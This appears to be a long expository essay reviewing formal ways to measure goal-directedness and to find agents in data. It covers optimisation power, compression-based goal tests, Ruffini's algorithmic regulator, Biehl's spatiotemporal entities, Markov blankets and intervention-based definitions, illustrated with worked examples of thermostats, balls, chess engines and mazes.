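If we suppose that an engine wants nothing, it scores zero, because every policy does equally well, including the simplest. If we suppose that it wants to lose, almost any policy does at least as well as the engine, so the bits used to describe the goal aren't offset by a need for a complex policy. Adding the complexity of the goal to that of the policy can't separate these accounts from the one in which the engine wants to win, but subtracting the goal's complexity from the policy's picks out the goal of winning.

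They do so because Kosoy defines a goal in advance as something the system's behaviour promotes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, which observations alone cannot justify. Orseau and colleagues make a similar assumption by using a planner that usually takes the best action. MEG is less restrictive, so fleeing the cheese scored as high as finding it.

The theorem therefore refutes the claim that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are enough to recover a system's goal, but it doesn't rule out scoring how well some goal accounts for the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* likewise separates the question of which goal a system is optimising from how far it can be seen as optimising any goal. Someone who means to exercise but watches television every evening could score well for the goal of watching television, and an observer who attributed that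 goal would predict most evenings correctly. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, with a stance they take to find out what someone prefers and help them get it. Watching television would be the wrong goal to attribute for that second purpose.

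## Predicting the outcome rather than the actions

MEG and the test by Orseau and colleagues rate a goal by how well it predicts a system's individual actions, so a chess engine scores lower on MEG when several moves win equally well. But someone who knows that the engine is trying to win can often predict a game's result even when they can't predict its moves.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would predict the best move he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief affects only his forecast of the result, in which he puts most of the probability on final positions that Kasparov has won.

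In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had started from another part of town. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by running a model forward step by step. Even a shortcut, such as working out which face a coin will show if it turns over once a minute, can be used for any minute along the way, whereas Yudkowsky can predict only the end of the drive. His prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the city.

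Predicting the destination still compresses the record of turns. Suppose the drive has 20 junctions with three options each, the observer has a map, and random turning would be equally likely to end at any of 1,000 places. Recording the turns takes 20 × log₂ 3, or 31.7 bits. One route in 1,000 ends at the airport, so knowing the destination saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The other 21.7 bits specify which of the routes to the airport the driver took. On a drive with 200 junctions, the same 10 bits would be only 3 percent of the record, so a test that required a large saving on the actions could easily miss the goal.

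Unpredictable actions with a predictable outcome might therefore be a better sign of an agent than predictable actions. But a ball in a pinball machine also bounces unpredictably and predictably ends up at the bottom. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* suggests distinguishing the two cases by what an observer must know to predict the outcome. According to this reader, an observer who knows the probability of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but one who knows the probability of each of Kasparov's choices can't predict his win without also knowing that he is trying to win.

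This is true only of an observer who knows little chess. Someone who knew how likely both players were to make each move in every position could predict the result by simulating thousands of games and counting the wins. Yudkowsky assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, so each player would win about equally often in games simulated from those probabilities, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Attributing a goal to Kasparov therefore lets him predict something he couldn't predict from his move-by-move probabilities, while attributing one to the pinball wouldn't improve his predictions.

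### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky puts a number on how well a system steers towards what it prefers. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it reached. The optimisation power in bits is

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes).

An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. If some outcomes were more likely than others to begin with, the observer adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, instead of counting them. The score then measures how surprising such a good result would be if nothing were optimising. Kosoy's score has a similar form, but uses the length of the simplest policy that does as well instead of the share of outcomes.

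Suppose that without a thermostat, every temperature in a 40-degree range would be equally likely. A thermostat that keeps the room within one degree of its setting confines it to a twentieth of that range, so it scores log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A ball that rolls to the lowest of 1,000 cells scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for the goal of being low. By this measure, the ball is a much stronger optimiser than the thermostat. A Brownian particle that is equally likely to end up in any of the cells averages about 1.4 bits for any goal that ranks all the cells, because chance alone puts it in the better half of them half the time and in the best quarter a quarter of the time.

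The chess engine's score depends on which outcomes the observer counts. If a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely beforehand, beating the world champion scores only log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. But suppose the observer compares the engine with a player who picks legal moves at random, and only three of the 30 moves at each of 40 turns keep a win possible. The random player would win one game in 10⁴⁰, so the engine scores 133 bits.

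*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures of this kind and includes a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what would happen if the system didn't act. This helps with the thermostat, because people know what happens to a room when they switch the heating off. It is less clear what would happen if a ball didn't act. If it would still roll, the default outcome is the lowest cell and the ball scores zero, but if it would stay where someone put it, it scores 10 bits as before. The falling stone posed the same problem for MEG.

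### When a goal is worth its cost

An observer can always find a goal after the fact, for example by claiming that some mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence that 30 coin tosses produced. Yudkowsky tests such claims with a two-part code. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. Naming the sequence of 30 tosses as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

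The ball in the valley passes this test. Naming one cell as its goal takes about 10 bits, and if 100 balls all end up there, the goal saves about 1,000. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition because "it always lands heads" is enough, without saying that the coin wants to. The ball fails too, because "it rolls downhill until friction stops it" predicts the final cell at least as well as a desire to be low.

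Yudkowsky thinks explaining a system by its goals works better than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb the system enough that they can no longer predict its steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A closed road, for example, would change a friend's route to the airport but not the destination. He acknowledges that this condition depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind, like one of Nozick's Martians, might have no use for the intentional stance even towards humans.

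Readers of the post raised two further problems. One reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a range. Finding the highest peak seems to take more ability, but if the two landscapes are the same size and the end points are equally rare, the scores are equal. A reply treats the difference as one of effort, which the measure deliberately ignores because what takes effort depends on who is searching. To a far more capable mind, even chess might look like water running downhill. Ignoring effort explains why the ball can score so highly. It also means that a high score can come from the shape of the landscape, without the system doing anything clever.

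Another reader compared the measure to the misuse of p-values in statistics, because it is based on the probability of a result at least this good without an optimiser. Judging whether there is an optimiser also requires knowing how likely this particular result would be with one. Suppose any optimiser in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

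### A ball in a valley

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same target when something disturbs it. The second condition adds little to the first, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point there.

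A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition. It rolls to the centre from anywhere inside the valley, even if someone nudges it on the way. Flint uses the ball to illustrate that every basin has an edge, since a ball placed outside the valley will roll somewhere else or not at all. He describes the world as containing countless such basins, large and small, which people can tip things into and then let go. His definition therefore covers much more than agents. The ball isn't a counterexample to it, but the definition would need a further condition to serve as a test for agency.

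The definition excludes the robot that endlessly circles four squares, because if someone moves it elsewhere, it circles there and never returns to its old squares. It also excludes a Brownian particle in open liquid, which has no place to return to. A room with a thermostat qualifies, since the temperature returns to the setting after someone opens a window for a while. So does a chess engine together with its board and a weak opponent. The engine will probably still win if someone removes one of its pawns, though removing its queen and both rooks might put the position outside the basin.

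Some optimisers reach their target without approaching it gradually. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation once, rather than by improving a first guess. One can still treat the computer's memory as the configuration and the finished answer as the target. But changing a few bits halfway through the calculation could make the answer wrong, so the program might be less of an optimising system than the ball.

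The target also has to be small compared with the basin, so the observer needs a way to measure both. If the observer counts cells, a basin of 1,000 cells with a target of one cell gives the same 10 bits as Yudkowsky's formula.

### Utility written as a code length

Yudkowsky's idea that a goal should shorten the description of what happens has an exact counterpart for utility functions, which John Wentworth states in the title of his 2021 post, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*.

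Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x. The corresponding probability distribution gives better outcomes more probability:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal code for P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of utility therefore makes an outcome's codeword one bit shorter. If a policy leads to outcomes with a distribution Q, the average code length is

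E[−log₂ P(x)] = log₂ Z − E[u(x)],

with both averages taken over Q. Z is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest average code.

Suppose a room can be too cold, right or too hot, with utilities of 0, 3 and 0. Z is then 2^0 + 2^3 + 2^0 = 10, and the codewords take 3.32 bits for "too cold" and "too hot" and 0.32 bits for "right". If all three states are equally common without a thermostat, the average codeword length is 2.32 bits. A thermostat that keeps the room right 90 percent of the time raises the average utility by 1.7, from 1 to 2.7, and shortens the average codeword by 1.7 bits, from 2.32 to 0.62.

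Here the goal fixes the code in advance and the system changes the world to fit it, whereas an observer compressing a record, as in earlier sections, adjusts the code to fit the behaviour. The average code length is the entropy of Q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, so a system can shorten it by making the outcome less uncertain or by making outcomes more like those the goal favours.

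The identity holds for every utility function with a finite Z, so it can't show that a system has a goal. For the ball in the valley, setting u to minus the height gives low positions short codewords, and the ball minimises the codeword length. If there are finitely many outcomes and u is zero for all of them, all codewords have the same length, so every system minimises the average length, including the Brownian particle. The derivation only rewrites a utility function as a code and uses no facts about the system. An observer therefore needs another way to find out whether a system maximises some utility function, and can then use the identity to restate the answer in bits.

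A system's preferences also do not determine a unique code. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the codewords, just as it changed the predictions for the mouse when β was fixed at 1. Some utility functions have no such code because their Z is infinite. One example is a utility equal to the number of paperclips in the world, if that number has no upper limit.

### Ruffini's regulator

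To use a code built from the goal, the observer has to know the goal first. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity instead, so the observer only needs to see whether the system makes the world simpler. He is trying to make more rigorous a well-known 1970 claim by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics have found their definitions loose and their proof unconvincing.

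Ruffini represents the world and the regulator as two programs, W and R, that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The world produces an output, such as a list of temperatures. The observer also considers a run with the regulator off, in which it sends only zeros. If the output has complexity a with the regulator on and b with it off, the gap is

Δ = b − a,

and R is a good regulator if Δ is positive. In practice, one can estimate both complexities by compressing the two outputs with the same program.

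Suppose hourly temperatures vary independently, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees without a thermostat and 0.5 degrees with one. If the variation is bell-shaped, each halving of the standard deviation saves one bit per reading. Going from 8 to 0.5 takes four halvings, so the thermostat saves 4 bits an hour, or about 4,000 bits over 1,000 hours.

Ruffini measures what the two programs have in common by

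M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. He says that the regulator contains a model of the world when M is positive. It doesn't have to contain a working replica. His main theorem is that, given the output with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair of programs satisfies

P(W, R) ≤ C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^−Δ,

where C is a constant that depends on the reference machine.

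The proof uses Solomonoff's weights, which make a pair's probability about 2^(a − K(W,R)), where K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). With the regulator off, the world program alone produces an output of complexity b, so K(W) is at least b, up to a constant. Together these give an exponent of at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), and Ruffini drops K(R) because it can only lower the bound. He concludes that the chance of M falling at least k bits short of Δ shrinks in proportion to 2^−k. A large Δ would then be strong evidence that the regulator carries a lot of information about the world.

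The theorem doesn't assume linearity or a particular regulator design, but it does assume that both programs are deterministic and that no outside noise enters. In the thermostat example, W therefore has to include all the weather.

### What the thermostat knows

Ruffini compares his result with the internal model principle, a theorem of control theory. Under certain conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. A simple on/off thermostat doesn't cancel disturbances perfectly, because the temperature keeps cycling around the setting, but Ruffini still counts it as a regulator. Its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room, the room responds slowly, and the weather and the setting usually change little from one moment to the next. On his account, this is a very compressed model of the world, so M is positive.

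However, two programs can't have more in common than the shorter one contains. If the thermostat's rule takes 20 bits, M is at most about 20, far below the gap of 4,000. By the theorem, a world paired with this thermostat has a probability of at most C × 2^−3,980, even though such thermostats are common. A more elaborate controller does no better, because if we keep the K(R) that Ruffini drops, every pair with this gap has a probability of at most about C × 2^−4,000, however much the two programs share.

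These probabilities are so small because Ruffini conditions only on the output with the regulator on. A steady temperature is a simple output, and its most likely explanation is a simple world where the temperature would have been steady anyway. An observer who has also seen the room without heating can rule out such worlds. The remaining explanations all need at least b bits, so their total probability is only about 2^−Δ or less. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 cancels the penalty in the theorem. The more probable regulators are then those that take few extra bits to describe once the world has been described, either because they share a lot with the world or just because they are short. Ruffini's conclusion that M is probably close to Δ therefore doesn't seem to follow for an observer who has seen both runs.

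A regulator may need very little information about what it regulates. If a falling stone lands on the off switch of a radio playing static, the output changes from random noise to silence, and the gap is nearly the whole length of the noise. The stone counts as an excellent regulator, even though it has almost nothing in common with the static. Ruffini accepts that comparing one run with the regulator on and one with it off can't strictly prove that M is positive, because a regulator may simplify the output by chance.

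He also describes a case where chance is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose the world combines a fixed string with the regulator's signal, bit by bit, so that each signal gives a different output. If an unrelated regulator sends a random signal, the chance that it makes the output Δ bits simpler is at most 2^(1−Δ). Noise-cancelling headphones that played a stored recording would be in this position, since they would need a recording that matched the noise. Headphones with a microphone need only a short rule for reversing whatever they pick up. The thermostat is like these headphones, because its thermometer keeps supplying information that its program doesn't contain.

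### The same objective for every regulator

Ruffini also argues that a good regulator behaves as if it had a model, an objective and a planner. The model is the shared information M, and the objective is to make the output as simple as possible. The planner is the rule that turns past signals into the next one, and he acknowledges that every deterministic regulator trivially has such a rule. He presents this as a way of describing the regulator, without claiming that anything inside it plans or calculates complexity.

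The objective is the same for every regulator, so it leaves out most of what people mean by a goal. Thermostats set to 20 degrees, 25 degrees or an unbearable 40 degrees can all make the room's temperature equally simple.

A chess engine may not count as a regulator. If the output is the list of moves, it is probably more complicated with the engine on than with it off. If the output is only the result of each game, an engine that always wins produces a simple record. But an engine that is switched off loses every game on time, which produces an equally simple record, so the gap in complexity is about zero. Ruffini advises choosing an output that isn't already simple with the regulator off, and suggests a randomised regulator as another check. If random moves win some games and lose others, comparing the engine with them would restore the gap. The result then depends on the choice of comparison,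 as it did for optimisation power.

The observer also has to decide where the regulator ends and the world begins. In the version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* published in 2026, Ruffini suggests trying different boundaries and treating the parts that produce the largest gap as agents. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), a preprint that builds on his theorem, adds that a persisting pattern is an agent only if its regulator lies inside it. By that standard, a warm house might be a better candidate for an agent than its thermostat.

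## Finding an agent when no boundary is given

Ruffini suggests trying different boundaries between a regulator and its world, but most of the tests so far assume that someone has already divided the data into a system, its inputs and its outputs. Suppose an observer has only the full history of a Game of Life grid, a list of which cells were on at each step. Before looking for goals, the observer has to decide which cells belong together at one step and which cells at later steps make up the same thing. The observer needs these boundaries to sort the influences that cross them into inputs and outputs.

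Even a glider can't be defined as a fixed set of cells, because it soon leaves its original cells. In *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Polani, Biehl and Ikegami use an imaginary model of the whole biosphere to argue that any representation of agents must allow for metabolism, motility and "counterfactual variation". For example, a fox replaces its atoms, moves around, and might have been elsewhere or never existed if history had gone differently.

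In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) therefore looks for agents among patterns in space and time. A pattern fixes the values of some cells at some time steps and leaves everything else open. It can follow a glider across the grid, and it can occur in one history of the grid but not in another.

### Parts that make one another probable

Almost all patterns are arbitrary collections of cells. Biehl picks out the ones that form a single thing by requiring every part to make the other parts more probable. Half a soap bubble hardly ever exists without the other half, but its presence barely changes the probability of a rock on the ground. The same applies over time, since a bubble now makes a bubble nearby a moment later much more likely.

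Specific local integration (SLI) measures this for one way of cutting a pattern into parts:

SLI = log₂ [ p(pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

Suppose two fair coins always agree, and both land heads. The pattern "heads, heads" has a probability of 0.5, as does heads on each coin alone, so the SLI is log₂(0.5/(0.5 × 0.5)), or 1 bit. Encoding the coins separately takes 2 bits and encoding them together takes 1, so SLI is the number of bits saved by treating the parts as a whole.

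If the coins agree only 90 percent of the time, "heads, heads" has a probability of 0.45 and an SLI of 0.85 bits, while "heads, tails" has a probability of 0.05 and an SLI of −2.3 bits. The same two coins can therefore form a whole when they agree but not when they disagree.

A pattern with more than two parts can be cut in several ways. If a third, unrelated coin also lands heads, cutting the pattern into three single coins still gives an SLI of 1 bit, but cutting the third coin off from the other two gives log₂(0.25/(0.5 × 0.5)) = 0. Biehl defines a pattern's complete local integration as its smallest SLI over all possible cuts, and counts the pattern as an entity only if this minimum is above zero. The three coins therefore don't form an entity, though the first two do.

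Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, prove that these entities can also be found by cutting the whole history into pieces. If every finer version of a cut has a higher SLI, each piece of that cut is either a single cell at a single step or an entity, and every entity in the history is a piece of some such cut. This makes the definition less arbitrary, but Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no independent problem to which the entities are the solution. Without one, they say, the entities may be artefacts of a mistaken approach.

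When two gliders collide and one comes out, the method could in principle determine whether either original glider survived. An original glider has survived if it and the glider that comes out together form an entity. Methods that pick out gliders separately at each step cannot determine this.

However, the calculation is far too large to carry out. A grid of 100 cells followed for ten steps has 1,000 cell values, and its history contains about 10³⁰¹ different patterns. Checking one pattern of 20 cell values means comparing about 52 trillion ways of dividing it into parts. Biehl and colleagues lacked the computing power to find gliders this way, so they drew the ones in their illustrations by hand.

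Biehl calculates the entities for two tiny systems, each with two binary variables and three time steps. In one, the variables are independent and never change. If each starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, the value of one variable over all three steps has a complete local integration of 1 bit. But so does its value at the first and third steps alone. The definition therefore allows an entity to be absent at the middle step, even when the thing we would naturally identify is present at all three.

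### Crystals, gliders and distant clocks

A crystal easily passes this test, because the positions of some of its atoms make the positions of the others much more probable. It may score higher than a fox, because SLI is the minimum over all cuts and so is limited by a pattern's most loosely connected part. Each atom's position in a perfect crystal is determined by the others. In a fox, the rest of the body is weak evidence of exactly where a particular water molecule is, so cutting off that molecule gives a low SLI. A glider probably passes as well, since three or four of its cells are good evidence for the rest.

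The test also does not require the parts to affect one another. Two clocks in different cities that follow the same radio signal agree, just as the two coins do. Each clock's reading makes the other's more probable, so the test counts them as an entity, even though stopping one would not affect the other.

### What turns an entity into an agent

Biehl follows the common view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. Action is hard to define inside a cellular automaton because the automaton's rule causes everything that happens. Biehl and Polani's 2015 proposal made apparent actions depend on what one observer could predict. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), they instead look for events that could not have been predicted at the time from anything outside the entity.

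An entity acts at a given step if a second entity could have occupied the same cells at that step, in the same surroundings, and differed from the first at the next step. The surroundings are the same in both cases, so they contain no information about which entity is present. An observer elsewhere on the grid is part of the surroundings, so it can't know what will happen next.

Biehl notes that a glider can act in this sense, but so can a variable that never changes. If the variable is 0, it could have been 1 in the same surroundings and would then have stayed 1 at the next step, so staying at 0 counts as an action under the definition. A falling stone also acts if nothing around it reveals its speed, because a faster stone in the same place would have been somewhere else a moment later. Biehl reports that one of the actions he found in his tiny systems seems to cast doubt on the motivation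 for the definition.

A further difficulty is that random events can count as actions. If the position of the particle hopping around a ring of 1,024 cells is treated as a single variable, two successive positions have a joint probability of 1/2,048, while the product of their separate probabilities is about one in a million. The SLI is therefore 9 bits, and the particle's path is an entity. Its next hop is unpredictable, so it also counts as acting at every step. Biehl and Polani agree that random events should not count as the actions of agents, but they leave it to the definition of an entity, or of goal-directedness, to exclude them.

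They define perception as everything in the surroundings that affects an entity. Surroundings that give the entity the same probabilities for its next step count as the same perception. For a simple thermostat, every temperature below the setting is one perception. This works well if entities with the same past cannot occur together, but Biehl's entities can occur together. For example, the unchanging variable followed for two steps and the same variable followed for three are different entities with a shared past. The observer must then choose which of them to include, and different choices can give different perceptions.

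Biehl does not define goal-directedness. Under the existing definitions, crystals, stones and Brownian particles can all be entities that act, so distinguishing them from agents would depend almost entirely on a definition of goals. An observer could apply one of the earlier tests to each entity, but would first have to turn its actions and perceptions into a list of options and inputs.

### Separating inside from outside by prediction

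Other researchers start with the boundary. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the standard definition, in which a Markov blanket for a set of variables is a second set that makes the first independent of everything else. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside does not improve predictions about the inside.

For agents, researchers usually divide the blanket into sensory variables S, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables A, through which the inside affects the outside. If I is the inside, E is everything else and a prime marks the next time step, one version of the condition is

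P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) × P(E′ | I, S, A).

A thermostat's Markov blanket consists of the thermometer reading, which is its sensory state, and the heater's on/off state, which is its active state. The state of the control circuit is internal. The weather affects the circuit only through the thermometer, so anyone who knows the reading can ignore the weather when predicting what the circuit will do. A blanket may show where a thing ends, but it doesn't show that the thing is an agent. A stone has a blanket too, because heat from the air reaches its interior only through its surface.

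Biehl examines a 2013 simulation in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston used blankets to find a living thing among 128 particles. The particles affect one another only at short range. Friston recorded which particles had come close during the previous 256 seconds, took the eight most strongly interconnected as the inside, and used their connections to find the blanket. This always gives exactly one inside, because he fixed the number of particles in advance. If another clump becomes better connected, the method can select that clump as the inside instead, and it provides no way to tell whether the new inside is the same thing as the old one. Friston also argues that the inside appears to infer what is outside and that its actions appear to preserve the whole. If so, he has a complete definition of an agent, but Biehl considers this an open question.

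Blankets also fail for the moving fox, because a fixed set of variables can't stay around it. abramdemski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, called attempts to represent agents' boundaries with blankets doomed, but withdrew the argument after a reader's comment. One way round the problem is to use variables that move with the agent, such as "the temperature of the fox's skin" instead of "the temperature at this point in the field". In the discussion of that post, one objection to a different suggestion was that inputs and outputs are hard to recover when variables aren't connected to a causal graph. To use variables that move with the fox, the observer must also have found the fox already.

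### A search through unlabelled data

One proposed algorithm looks for blankets in a table of numbers without being told what any column represents. It first discards variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest by mutual information, the number of bits one variable gives about another. For each group, it checks whether the inside and outside still share information once the blanket is known. With real boundaries they always share a little, so the algorithm allows up to a small amount, ε. If a group fails this check, the algorithm tries again with fewer and larger groups. Finally, it labels the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

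The developer tested the algorithm on simulated data from simple controllers in a shared environment. When controllers competed for resources or otherwise interacted, it quickly merged them into one agent. It might well merge two chess engines playing a long match for the same reason. It also merged separate solar panels that responded identically to sunlight. This is the same problem as with the radio clocks, since grouping by shared information doesn't distinguish things that are connected from things that only have a common cause.

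The algorithm also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so the developer adjusted the simulated controllers to avoid such variables. This tendency could be a serious weakness in a search for goals. If nobody touches a thermostat's dial during recording, the setting is constant and the algorithm discards it, even though the setting is what represents the thermostat's goal.

Once the algorithm has found an agent, the plan is to infer its reward from its inputs and outputs by inverse reinforcement learning, with a prior over rewards. The developer has not implemented this step, and it would face the same difficulties as any other attempt to infer goals from behaviour. The search needs a lot of data, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of variables. An unrecorded common cause can also lead the algorithm to draw the boundary in the wrong place.

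A working draft from February 2026, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, adds a way to choose the scale of description. The method picks the scale with the most "effective information", which is how much an observer would learn about the next state from the present one if every present state were equally likely. Suppose a system has eight states. Each of the first seven is followed by any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.54 bits. If the observer groups the first seven into one state, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

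The draft argues that in systems under selection pressure, the scale with the most effective information is also the one where Markov blankets form. Even if this is right, the eight-state example shows that a high score doesn't require a goal, because at the higher-scoring scale the system just stays in whichever of its two states it starts in. The observer still has to decide what to record. Even *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents by how they would respond to changes in the effects of their actions, starts from a given set of variables.

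### A probability for every goal of every structure

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) sets out to state preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world that consists only of cells. He considers every structure, meaning every finite set of cells with their values at some step, and asks how probable it is that the structure has each possible utility function. This means he does not have to find the agents first.

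For a structure str that exists at step i and a utility function u, Bayes's rule gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's weights for it, which make simpler goals more likely. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure at that step if it wanted to maximise u. P(str@i) is the sum of the product of these two over all utility functions. The agent choosing the structure is imaginary, but Oesterheld treats "u is the structure's goal" and "someone who wanted u chose the structure" as the same hypothesis because the second describes how the data could have come about.

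If many other structures would serve a goal equally well, someone choosing a structure for that goal could have picked any of them, so the structure that exists is weak evidence for the goal. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, which increases with or without most structures, so we don't usually say that those structures want to increase it.

He expects meaningless structures to have a high probability only for constant utility functions, which represent indifference. To see when this happens, suppose that a fraction f of all structures on some set of cells fully achieves a goal. A chooser with that goal picks at random from those structures, while an indifferent chooser picks at random from all of them. A structure that achieves the goal is then 1/f times as likely to come from the first chooser as from the second. This gives −log₂ f bits of evidence for the goal, which is Yudkowsky's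 optimisation power. Subtracting the extra bits needed to state the goal gives the final odds in bits.

For a square of 100 cells in a random-looking arrangement, the goal "these cells have exactly these values at this step" has an optimisation power of 100 bits. If that goal takes 150 bits to state, including the place and time, and indifference takes 5, the odds are 2⁴⁵ to 1 in favour of indifference, as Oesterheld would want. But if all 100 cells are off, the goal "these cells are off at this step" might take only 50 bits to state, and the odds become 2⁵⁵ to 1 in favour of the square having that goal. A crystal would get a similar result, because its regular arrangement is also short to describe and rare among all possible arrangements.

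Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between possible histories, and empty squares could be an example. One remedy would be to replace the indifferent chooser with the automaton's own dynamics. Many Life grids are mostly empty after a while, so an empty square would then be expected without assuming a goal. Biehl makes a related criticism of a method that scores patterns by their approximate Kolmogorov complexity. The method gives a pattern the same score in every automaton, although the pattern might be an agent under one rule and an accident under another. Biehl's own measure takes its probabilities from the system's dynamics.

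The formula also can't be applied as it stands. Solomonoff's weights are uncomputable, and the sum runs over all structures and all possible utility functions. Defining what a rational chooser would pick requires a settled theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have. Applying the formula to the real world would require complete information about every particle and a translation from cells into physics. Because every set of cells counts, the sum would include a chess computer built in the Game of Life along with a huge number of overlapping near-copies, each missing a few cells.

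## What interventions and internal structure add

Suppose the heating in three identical rooms switches on and off at the same moments all winter. The first room has a thermostat. The second has a lookup table that lists "on" or "off" for every possible temperature reading. The third has a planner, a program that predicts the heater's effect on the room and picks the action that brings the temperature nearer to the setting. Any test that uses only the record of behaviour gives the same answer for all three. An observer has to change something in the rooms or look inside the devices to tell them apart.

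### Why a goal should keep predicting

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a related objection to defining agency by the intentional stance. Arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on how a system will behave in situations nobody has seen yet. If "it has a goal" only means that a goal has predicted its behaviour well so far, one can still ask why the goal should continue to do so. None of the situations observed so far involved human extinction, so successful predictions in them are little evidence about one that does. Shah thinks the argument needs more, such as details of the mechanism, trends in the evidence, or an analysis of the kinds of system that training tends to produce.

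One reply in the same discussion was that an observer can also require a goal-based model to predict behaviour in new situations. The observer would then want the model to match the processes that produce the behaviour, which takes assumptions about how the system works inside. According to the reply, these assumptions add to the intentional stance, which still describes what people mean by "agent". That may be right about the word, but Shah's point about evidence still holds, because the reason to trust the prediction now comes from the assumptions.

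Another participant mentioned a metal ball that seems to have a goal because a magnet is moving it. Attributing that goal to the ball might predict its path very well until someone takes the magnet away.

### From one maze to many

Changing the environment can reverse which of two descriptions of an agent's behaviour is shorter. Suppose a robot moves through a maze of 100 cells towards one of the four corners, and the observer has a map. A table that gives one of four moves for each cell takes 200 bits. A planner that finds the shortest route through any maze might take 1,000 bits, plus 2 bits to name the corner. For a single maze, the table is much shorter, even if the robot does plan.

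Each new maze needs its own table, but the planner and the goal stay the same. If the robot's behaviour fits the goal in every maze, the goal description is shorter once there are six or more mazes. If the robot departs from the best route in a tenth of the cells, correcting the planner's predictions takes about 63 bits per maze, and the goal description is shorter once there are eight or more.

| Mazes | Tables (bits) | Planner and goal (bits) | Planner and goal, a tenth of moves wrong (bits) |
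|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,002 | 1,065 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,316 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,002 | 1,378 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,002 | 1,504 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,002 | 7,277 |

Watching the robot for longer in the first maze would not have the same effect, because the first table already covers every cell. The choice of mazes matters too, as the choice of situations did for MEG, because the observer needs mazes in which the rival descriptions predict different moves. If every maze is one winding corridor, the rule "go forward, and turn when blocked" predicts every move and takes only a few dozen bits.

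This partly answers Shah. After 20 mazes, the goal description is 2,998 bits shorter than the tables and, unlike them, also predicts what the robot will do in the next maze. But a third description, in which the robot heads for the corner in mazes of up to 100 cells and for the exit in larger ones, fits the record equally well. If stating that exception takes 20 extra bits, Solomonoff's weights make this description about a million times less likely than the plain goal. Those odds are reliable only if exceptions are rare, which is a poor assumption if the robot's designer had a reason to include one.

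### Testing whether a system adapts

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

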